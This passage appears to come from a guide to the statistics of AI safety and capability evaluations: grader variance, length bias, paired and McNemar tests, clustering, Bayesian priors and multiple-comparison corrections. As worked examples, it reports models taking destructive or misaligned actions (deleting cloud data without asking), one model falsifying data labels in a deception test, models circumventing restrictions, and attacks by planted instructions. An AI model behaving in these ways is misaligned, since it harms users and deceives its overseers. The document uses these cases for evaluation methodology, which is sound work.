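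*AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a similar test for projects in which different people marked different answers, and reports that about 100 labelled answers are often enough. It warns that such tests can't detect errors that the grader shares with the humans. If the humans hardly agree among themselves, passing the test is only weak evidence that the grader can stand in for an expert.

### How much depends on the choice of grader?

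Two reasonable graders can give the same model different scores, and the usual standard error leaves this out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much it matters. The model treats each mark as a sum of effects:

mark = overall average + item + prompt wording + temperature + grader + interactions between pairs of these + leftover noise

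Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, for instance one grader being unusually strict about one item. For a test with *N* items, *V* wordings of the grading prompt and *M* graders, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

σ²<sub>item</sub>/*N* + σ²<sub>wording</sub>/*V* + σ²<sub>grader</sub>/*M* + σ²<sub>item×grader</sub>/(*NM*) + σ²<sub>wording×grader</sub>/(*VM*)

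Adding items doesn't reduce the terms for wording and grader, because *N* doesn't appear in them. A test with one grader and a million prompts would have a tiny published margin of error, but its score could still be several points away from the score another grader would give.

Messing took 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate and collected answers from four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After three refusals were dropped, 141 items remained, each a prompt with one model's answer. Three language models graded them, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The variance of the average score broke down as follows:

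| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Particular graders on particular items | 16.7% |
| Particular graders with particular wordings | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three rows that involve graders add up to 73%, and the total stayed between 68% and 83% when any one grader was left out. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large.

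Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with three graders, five wordings and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as one grader with one wording, but brought only a further 5% reduction. A team that can't spend more could use more graders on fewer items, which cut the standard error by 9% on the same budget.

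On 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, averaging three graders and five wordings also raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders rated answers on a scale. When they chose between two answers, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. Averaging also makes a leaderboard harder to game. On the same matches, a developer who submitted 27 equally good variants and published the best could expect to gain 56 rating points with a single grader and one wording, but 32 with the averaged panel.

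In the safety test, the wording of the prompt had little effect by itself, but this holds only when every version asks for the same thing. On MMLU, which needs no grader, four wordings of the questions explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the variance explained by wording to 70%.

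Three graders are too few to show how much graders vary in general, and 36 prompts are a small sample. MLCommons, which funded the work, has used a single specially trained evaluator since version 1.2 of AILuminate, so the 43.8% applies to general-purpose models rather than its current grader. A panel also can't remove an error that all its members make.

When Kaplan compared versions of two small open models, the models' own variability outweighed the noise from the grader, the opposite of Messing's result. The two results are compatible because Messing asked how far a score would move with a different grader, while Kaplan kept the grader fixed and measured a change, so any constant leniency cancelled out. Messing's result therefore matters more to a company that publishes an absolute failure rate than to one that compares two versions, as long as the latter has checked that the grader is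 equally accurate on both.

### Model family, order and length

Graders may favour answers from their own model family, because the style is familiar or because the two models share gaps in their knowledge. A model that lacks information about a drug interaction won't warn a patient about it, and as a grader it won't detect that the warning is missing. The problem is worst when a model grades its own answers, but it also arises between closely related models. On HealthBench, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade Fable 5.1 against criteria written by physicians, which limit the grader's discretion but don't remove it. Anthropic's honesty tests include one for self-recognition bias.

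An automated grader doesn't always favor models from its own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B also graded the answers, and its raw marks put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 4.8. Companies can check for favoritism by having graders from several developers mark the same answers. If a company's own grader gives the company's model a larger lead than the other graders do, experts should mark the disputed answers.

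Order matters when a grader compares two answers. If it picks the first answer 60% of the time when the two are equally good, a new model whose answers always come first would appear to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good model. Evaluators can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise.

Long answers tend to score well on rubrics because they have more chances to mention something that earns points. HealthBench Professional therefore comes with a length adjustment, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out as

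adjusted score = *s* − *c* × (*length* − 2,000)

where *s* is the score between 0 and 1, and *length* is the number of characters in the final answer. The constant *c* is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, the hardest part of the older test. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 therefore cost 2.9 points on the first and 7.8 on the second.

Adjusting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. KMed-31B led by roughly 42 points to 39 before the adjustment, but Sol led by 41.2 to 25.3 afterwards. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowered Fable 5.1's score from 74.2% to 62.1%, which implies that its answers averaged about 6,100 characters.

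A fixed penalty per character is crude because some questions need a long answer. The formula also rewards short answers that help nobody. Taken literally, it would give a score of 15 on HealthBench Hard to a 50-character refusal that earned no points. Publishing scores with and without the length adjustment, as Anthropic does, lets readers see how much depends on length. A team can also test its grader by padding some answers with harmless repetition and checking whether their scores go up.

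### Which answers should experts read?

Experts should read every flagged answer in the categories where a mistake could be most serious, and any answer on which graders disagree. Messing suggests that people review the particular items that graders disagree on, and that the team recalibrate or remove any grader that is consistently stricter or more lenient than the others.

Experts need to check a random sample of the answers the grader passed, as well as the ones it flagged. In the earlier example, experts who read all 600 flagged answers would remove the 289 false alarms and report a failure rate of 3.1%. The true rate is 3.7%, because the grader also passed 55 bad answers. A random sample of 500 passed answers would contain about three failures on average, so the sample should be larger for dangerous subjects.

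In a comparison of two models, the prompts on which they received different verdicts are especially worth rechecking, whichever model failed. A team that rechecked only the new model's apparent failures would correct the grader's mistakes against that model but not those against the baseline, making the new model look better than it is.

The experts shouldn't see the grader's verdict or know why the team chose each answer. The team should also record how it chose each answer, because mixing hand-picked hard cases with the random sample would distort the grader's measured error rates.

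### When the grader changes

A new grader makes old scores unusable as a baseline. Suppose the old grader flagged 6.0% of the baseline's answers, and the new one flags 5.0% of the new model's answers but only 4.8% of the baseline's stored answers. On the same scale, the new model is slightly worse than the baseline, although comparing its score with the old one would suggest a full point of improvement. The team should keep the baseline's answers and grade them again whenever it changes the grader's model, prompt or surrounding software, even for a small repair. For example, Anthropic updated its grading software for the Legal Agent Benchmark to display tracked changes in Word documents correctly, which could alter the marks of any model that used tracked changes.

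The team also has to measure the new grader's sensitivity and specificity. As Fiedler notes, this doesn't require new expert labels, because the new grader can mark answers that experts have already labelled. Evaluating a new model does require new expert labels, since its answers may cause grading errors that the baseline's answers did not.

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, as Kaplan points out, and the grader may be one of those models. A team can guard against this by recording the grader's exact version and having the grader mark a fixed set of old answers before each comparison. If those marks have shifted by more than they normally do between runs, the team regrades both of the models it is comparing.

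## Is the new model really better than the baseline?

Once the team has checked that the grader is about equally accurate on both models, it can compare their scores. The team has to rerun the baseline at about the same time as the new model, with the same prompts, settings and grader, even if the baseline hasn't changed since its release. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists reasons repeated runs differ, including random sampling of answers, hardware that doesn't always give identical results, and variation in test environments and evaluation procedures. If the team sends each prompt to both models in turn, a server fault or a software update will affect both about equally.

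OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff's past work. For each task, it gave both models the same conversation up to the last turn and had them write that turn again. An automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's.

### The 60 prompts that matter

In the earlier example, the baseline passed 922 of 1,000 held-out prompts and the candidate passed 938. Each prompt falls into one of four groups.

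| | Baseline passes | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model passes | 900 | 38 |
| New model fails | 22 | 40 |

The team wants to know whether the new model would also do better on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The usual test assumes that both models would pass the same share of them, which is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a gap of at least 1.6 points, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true.

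Treating the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.85² + 0.76²) = 1.14 points

The gap is 1.4 times its standard error. This ratio is called *z*, and by convention a result counts as statistically significant when *z* is beyond 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Here the p-value is 0.16.

That calculation would be right if each model had answered its own 1,000 prompts, because one model might then have received easier ones. These models answered the same prompts, so the team can score each prompt +1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the baseline passes and 0 otherwise. With *b* = 38 and *c* = 22, the standard error of the average is

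SE = √( ((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²) / *n* ) = √( (0.06 − 0.016²) / 1000 ) = 0.77 points

Now *z* is 2.1, the p-value is about 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.1 to 3.1 points. The team used the same data and only stopped counting the difficulty of the prompts, which both models shared, as uncertainty about the gap.

Most of this advice reached language-model testing through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic that borrows from long-established statistics. Miller calls the paired calculation a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that companies publish the correlation between two models' scores. A reader who has only the two standard errors can then calculate the paired one:

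SE<sub>paired</sub> = √( SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub> × correlation )

In the example the correlation is 0.54, which brings 1.14 points down to 0.77.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the models are equally good, each of the 60 is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

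χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 16² / 60 = 4.27

which gives a p-value of 0.039. The exact version skips the approximation and adds up the probabilities of every result at least as lopsided as 38 heads in 60 tosses. Its p-value is 0.052.

Outsiders can sometimes use the test without seeing the full table. In OpenAI's programming comparison, Sol had 39 more flags than Astra. If no task was flagged for both models, then 107 tasks were flagged for only one of them, and *z* is 39/√107 = 3.8. Any overlap makes *z* larger, up to 6.2 if every task flagged for Astra was also flagged for Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, unless the tasks are strongly related to one another.

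### What do a p-value and an interval mean?

A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean there is a 4% chance that the models are equally good, because that chance also depends on how many of the changes a company tests really help. Suppose a company tests 100 changes, of which 10 raise the pass rate by 1.6 points and 90 do nothing. With 1,000 prompts, a test like this one detects a real gain of that size only about half the time, so the 10 good changes produce about five significant gains. About 2.5% of the 90 useless changes, or roughly two, also look significantly better by luck, so nearly 30% of the significant gains are false.

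A large p-value doesn't show that two models are equal either. The unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.16 on the same answers for which the paired test gave 0.04. OpenAI described Astra's decline on hateful content in requests with images as not statistically significant, but readers need the confidence interval to know how large a decline the test could have missed.

An interval is more useful because it shows how large the difference might be. The interval from 0.1 to 3.1 points includes gains too small to notice and gains that would remove almost 40% of the baseline's failures. As with the interval for a single pass rate, the 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, not the probability that this particular interval does.

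Error bars can mislead readers about whether a new model beats the baseline. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) criticizes AI companies for often drawing bars that extend one standard error on each side. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to treat it as nearly certain. With 95% intervals, viewers can instead miss a significant difference. When two of these intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, so the difference can still be significant when they overlap slightly. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

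### Why 0.05 is a poor master

The new model's advantage over the baseline is significant at the 5% level under the ordinary McNemar test (p = 0.039) but not under the exact version. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free program for comparing models, applies a small correction to the ordinary test, which raises the p-value to 0.053. The ordinary test would also miss the 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.051, if an expert decided that the new model had actually failed one of its 38 winning prompts.

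The team still knows that the new model is probably a little better than the baseline and unlikely to be much worse. A rule that approves the model at p = 0.049 and rejects it at p = 0.051 leads to opposite decisions on nearly identical evidence, and it tempts people to pick the test that gives the answer they want. The team should choose its test before seeing the results and report the interval along with the p-value.

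A company that reports only its statistically significant gains will exaggerate them, even if every calculation is correct. If two models' results differ on 6% of 1,000 prompts, a measured gain must be at least 1.5 points to be significant. When the true gain is 1 point, about a quarter of such tests will be significant, and the measured gains in those tests will average about 2 points, twice the true gain.

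### Prompts that come in families

All of these figures assume that the 1,000 prompts are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 100 templates with ten variants each, and that the prompt-by-prompt differences between the models have a correlation of 0.1 within a template. The variance of the average then grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

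where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation. The standard error grows by √1.9 = 1.38, from 0.77 to 1.07 points. *z* falls to 1.5, the p-value rises to 0.13, and the interval now runs from −0.5 to 3.7 points. The 1,000 prompts are worth about 530 independent ones.

A team can calculate the clustered standard error from the data. It subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each template, and squares each total. It then adds the squares together, takes the square root, and divides by the number of prompts. If the variants in a template tend to favour the same model, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger.

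Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, the factor was 1.88. With ten versions of each problem, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 between results on versions of the same problem. The correlation is usually lower when comparing two models than when scoring one, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

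Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect by repeatedly sampling existing results. On GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates, a small model's average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the extra variants added little information.

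Coding tasks from the same software project were far less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04. But even a weak correlation matters when many tasks come from the same project. Drawing 40 tasks from only two projects raised the standard deviation by 25%, so the 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are very few clusters. Qiu resampled whole templates to form 95% intervals, but with ten templates the intervals contained the right score only 85% of the time. Coverage fell to 53% with two software projects and to zero with one, because differences between projects can't be measured from a single project. Qiu then estimated the correlation within clusters from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. A safety team can usually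 do the same because it has already run several older models on the same families of prompts.

### Question noise and answer noise

A model may pass a prompt on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this answer noise from question noise, the variation that comes from having picked these prompts rather than others. The two add up:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between answers to the same prompt

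Asking each question *K* times and averaging the results divides the variance from randomness in the model's answers by *K*, but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question instead of one then cuts the total variance of the model's score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can reduce it further, but never by more than two thirds in total.

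To apply this to the running example, the team first runs each model twice. Suppose each model disagrees with its own earlier verdict on 4% of prompts. A prompt with a pass probability of *p* produces such a disagreement with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice its answer variance, so each model contributes 0.02 to the variance of the difference. Of the total of 0.06, about 0.04 is answer noise and 0.02 is question noise. With five answers per prompt from each model, the standard error becomes

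√( (0.02 + 0.04/5) / 1000 ) = 0.53 points

If the gain stayed at 1.6 points, its *z* would then be 3.0. The team could get the same precision by answering about 2,150 prompts once each. That takes fewer than half as many answers but more than 1,100 new prompts, which experts have to write and label, so repeated answers to the existing prompts are often cheaper.

The five answers to each prompt are not independent, so a team that treated them as 5,000 separate results would get a standard error that is too small. It should first average the answers to each prompt and then compare the averages.

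Wang measured answer noise and question noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise is usually larger when both models answer the same questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining it with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

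One comparison on SWE-bench Verified used two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. A paired test gave a *z* of 1.7, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only one model's pass rate. On most of the tests, the standard error of the paired difference is close to that of a single model's score. The rule holds in the running example, where the three standard errors are 0.77, 0.76 and 0.85 points. But all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for refusals.

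Some published error bars cover only one kind of noise. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic's recent benchmark results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this means the problems were held fixed, so the bars show how much the score would change if the model answered the same problems again. They would be too short for judging how the model would do on new problems.

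Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise, because the noise may only turn into question noise. At a low temperature, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In a true/false test where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, always choosing the likelier answer makes every question a certain pass or a certain failure. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the team can no longer reduce the noise by averaging several answers to each question. Wang found a similar pattern on a test of code reasoning, where question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, with about the same total. A lower temperature also changes the model's behaviour, so the team would be testing something its customers don't use.

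A single trial of an agent can take hours. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical model of how success rates vary between tasks. Its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked the results from 80.

Averages can also understate risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack on a model succeeds 2% of the time, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed 26% of the time. Gray Swan therefore measured the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts in its tests of planted instructions, which OpenAI reports as 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

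### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

A paired permutation test uses repeated random shuffling instead of a formula. For each prompt, a program swaps the two models' scores with 50% probability. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap between the models is at least as large as the real one. With pass/fail scores, swapping changes nothing on the 940 prompts where the models agree, so the result depends only on the other 60, and the p-value is 0.052, the same as in the exact McNemar test. The permutation test is more useful for rubric scores and other marks between 0 and 1, which McNemar's test can't handle.

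The paired bootstrap randomly draws 1,000 prompts from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping both models' scores for each prompt together, then calculates the gap between the models. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps forms the interval, here again about 0.1 to 3.1 points. If the prompts come from templates, it should draw whole templates instead of individual prompts. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formula gives practically the same answer. It is more useful for complicated scores, such as a weighted mixture of categories.

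### What changes with small samples?

The normal approximation behind most of these formulas needs plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 test results for which they knew the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap had the same problem because it only reuses the same few results.

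For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a model passes 19 of 20 prompts, the ordinary interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. It pulls the estimate towards 50%, most strongly when there are few prompts, and always stays between 0% and 100%.

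Paired comparisons have their own small-sample problem, because only the prompts on which the models differ count. If a new model fixes five of the baseline's failures in a test of 50 long conversations and introduces no new ones, the ordinary McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.025. The exact test gives 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.063, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. Even when every difference favors the same model, the exact test needs at least six differences to reach the 5% level. Chandrahas uses the exact test when the models differ on fewer than 25 prompts.

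Bowyer and Miller disagree less than the title of Bowyer's paper suggests, since both accept the simple formulas for tests with thousands of questions. The full title includes "Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" (the CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the normal approximation). Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact cut-off, and argue that methods suited to small samples are just as easy to use and no worse in large ones. Using those methods by default seems better for pass rates near 100%, which are common in safety tests.

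### Zero failures

If a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Readers can use this to calculate an upper limit when a system card reports zero failures.

In OpenAI's programming comparison, the monitor's highest severity level is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. It flagged no such actions in 54,218 tasks for either model. With no cases in that many tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/54,218, or 55 per million tasks. This calculation assumes that the monitor would have recognised every case.

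Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation clearly made a difference, and the upper limit on the remaining rate is about one run in 6,700. But all of these runs repeat one task, so they measure Astra's behaviour on that task precisely and provide hardly any information about others, because repetition removes only the random variation in Astra's answers.

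Templates create the same problem in milder form. A model that passes 100 templates with ten variants each has passed 1,000 prompts, but if the variants of each template always pass or fail together, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/100 rather than 3/1,000.

Some reports give a failure rate of zero without a sample size. For example, OpenAI reports destructive actions in 2.9% of Sol's runs and 0.0% of Astra's in tests of office work, but doesn't give the number of runs. If each model had 1,000 runs, this would be 29 failures against none, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. If each had 100, it would be about three against none, and the exact p-value would be 0.25.

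Readers can sometimes infer the minimum number of runs from the reported rates. With a policy that makes the model ask for confirmation, Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of runs. This implies at least 400 runs, because a single failure in fewer would round to a higher figure. If Astra also had about 400 runs, its 0.0% in that category is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75%.

Astra's service disruption rate was 0.0% without the confirmation policy and 0.3% with it. A policy that makes a model more careful probably doesn't cause disruptions, so Astra's true rate without it is probably low rather than zero.

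### How many prompts does a test need?

A team can work out the size of the test before it writes any prompts. It chooses the smallest gain δ that it cares about, the significance level, and the power, which is the probability of a significant result if the gain is really δ. With a 5% level, the measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. So δ = 2.80 × SE, and solving for *n* gives

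*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

where *d* is the share of prompts on which the two models differ. To detect a gain of 1 point when the models differ on 6% of prompts, the team needs 7.85 × 0.0599 / 0.0001, or about 4,700 prompts. An unpaired test with pass rates of 92.2% and 93.2% would need about 10,600 prompts for each model.

| Smallest gain to detect | Models differ on 6% | Models differ on 3% | 6%, ten variants per template |
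|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 18,800 | 9,400 | 35,800 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 2,350 | 8,900 |
| 2 points | 1,170 | 580 | 2,200 |
| 3 points | 520 | 250 | 980 |

The last column uses the earlier correlation of 0.1. Before paying for 18,800 prompts, a team should ask whether a half-point change would alter any decision.

With 1,000 prompts, the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was 2.2 points or more. For a true gain of 1.6 points, the chance was 54%, so it isn't surprising that the result was so close to the significance threshold.

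Miller's version of the formula also accounts for the number of answers the model gives to each question. In one example, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. In another, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

The team has to keep to the sample size it chose. If it checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as the result is significant, it will get too many false positives. Five equally spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

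### Bayesian and classical answers

A classical test measures how surprising the data would be if the models were equal. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes which differences were plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. This gives a probability that the new model is better, which most people mistakenly think a p-value gives them.

A simple version uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Let *w* be the long-run share of these prompts that the new model wins. A uniform prior treats every value of *w* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 38 wins and 22 losses, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + 38, 1 + 22), which gives a 98% probability that *w* is above one half. A sceptical team might instead use Beta(20, 20) as its prior, which gives a 95% probability that *w* is between about 35% and 65% before seeing any data. This prior suits a company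 whose successive models are usually close.

| Wins and losses of the new model | Exact p-value | Probability it is better, uniform prior | Probability it is better, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 and 22 | 0.052 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 and 0 | 0.063 | 98% | 77% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 60 informative prompts, but it matters a great deal with five. If a team with only five reported just the 98%, readers couldn't tell how much of that figure came from the prior. The sceptical prior may be wrong too, but reporting the results under both priors shows readers that there is little data.

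Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the test results rather than anyone's expectations determine the interval. In their simulations of paired comparisons with few questions, every method except the Bayesian ones produced intervals that contained the true value much less often than stated. These simulations favored the Bayesian methods because they drew the true pass rates evenly between 0 and 100%, which matches the prior. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

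The Bayesian approach also works better with clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with several questions per passage, only a Bayesian model that included the passages gave correct intervals. A Bayesian analysis can also directly give the probability that a gain is large enough to matter in practice. In the running example, with independent prompts and a flat prior on the gain, the probability that the new model is more than 1 point better is about 78%.

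The American standards institute NIST recommends stating explicitly what a score is meant to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Only the uncertainty in generalized accuracy includes question noise. With the answer noise assumed earlier, the candidate's 1.6-point lead has a standard error of 0.63 points for these 1,000 prompts and 0.77 points for the wider population of similar prompts. A lead can therefore be statistically significant on a benchmark but not in general. A company deciding whether to release a model nearly always wants to know how it compares on generalized accuracy.

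Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. The method is common in other sciences, and teams can fit it with either classical or Bayesian software. Its simplest form uses the item response formula given earlier for replacing prompts, with *a* set to 1, and assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve. Fitting it to many models at once uses all their results to estimate how hard each question is. With data from 22 models, the method gave about the same scores as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. It requires extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary, notes that the method also offers ways to check some of them. A company could base its decision on the paired count, which assumes less, and use the mixed model to see where a difference comes from.

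Mixed-effects models can also show whether a test needs more questions or more answers to each question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their results were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more between questions. A team with money to spend should therefore write more table questions, but for the invalid arguments it should first try asking the same questions again.

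## How do many separate results become a release decision?

A paired test compares two models on one set of prompts, but a company runs many such tests before a release. Anthropic's harmful requests alone cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, so a team that compares two models in each area and language makes 112 comparisons. If the new model behaves exactly like the old one, about 5.6 of these will still be statistically significant at the 5% level. Roughly half will look like improvements and half like declines. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^112, or 99.7%.

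A team could therefore find a "significant decline" in almost any release, for example on Hindi requests about surveillance. A company looking for good news could just as easily find an improvement in one cell, and it would mislead readers if it reported that cell without mentioning the other 111.

### The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 112 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/112 = 0.00045. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, but each test then needs about 2.4 times as many prompts to detect a real change with the usual 80% power.

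Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as much. The team sorts its *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

With the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the team ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with a limit of *k* × 0.05/*m*. The team then accepts the result with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. If the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together, on average at most 5% of the accepted results will be false positives.

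Here are eight invented p-values for declines in different policy areas.

| Policy area | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Surveillance | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Violent extremism | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Disordered eating | 0.027 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Fraud | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Harassment | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
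| Elections | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Hate speech | 0.620 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, six of the declines are significant. With Bonferroni, only the decline for illegal drugs remains significant. Holm also keeps surveillance, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first five. These include disordered eating, even though its p-value of 0.027 exceeds its limit of 0.025, because fraud, further down the list, is within its own limit.

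Holm suits claims that a company plans to publish, where a single false one would mislead customers. The company can use Benjamini–Hochberg for a list of leads that reviewers will follow up, since a few false leads only waste some time. A team shouldn't use either method to dismiss a decline in a dangerous area, because both reduce false alarms but also miss more real changes. Missing a real decline on nerve agents is far worse than spending an afternoon reading transcripts because of a false alarm.

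### Which ranking claims survive?

Comparing several models also multiplies the tests, because *K* models form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. The rate would have been 26% for six independent tests, but these pairs share models, so their results are related. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate from 19% to 4%.

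Mandujano Reyes recommends analysing all the models together, with each score as a sum of effects:

score = overall average + model + question + noise

The question effect is random and accounts for the difficulty that all the models share. With only two models, the analysis gives the same answer as a paired test. With more than two, the analyst first runs an overall test for any difference among the models, and compares pairs only if that test is significant, correcting for multiple comparisons. When questions come in groups, such as school subjects, each group gets a random effect too.

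Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small open models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%, and the overall test was significant (p = 0.0005). Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly when each pair was tested on its own, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Only two remained significant in the random-effects model. The difference between first-placed Mistral-7B-v0.1 and fifth-placed Yi-6B narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

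Judging by the published averages, the two surviving claims are that the first- and second-placed models beat the last-placed one. Adjacent models in the ranking differed by at most 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the data don't support placing one above the other.

The analysis also has to include an effect for each question to get the full benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes at first included an effect for the subject but none for the question, which raised the standard error of a difference from 1.30 points to 1.57 and lost most of that benefit.

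Chandrahas used the comparison program evalci to recheck a published ranking of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, five of the eight gaps between adjacent models were significant.

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points | Survives Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|
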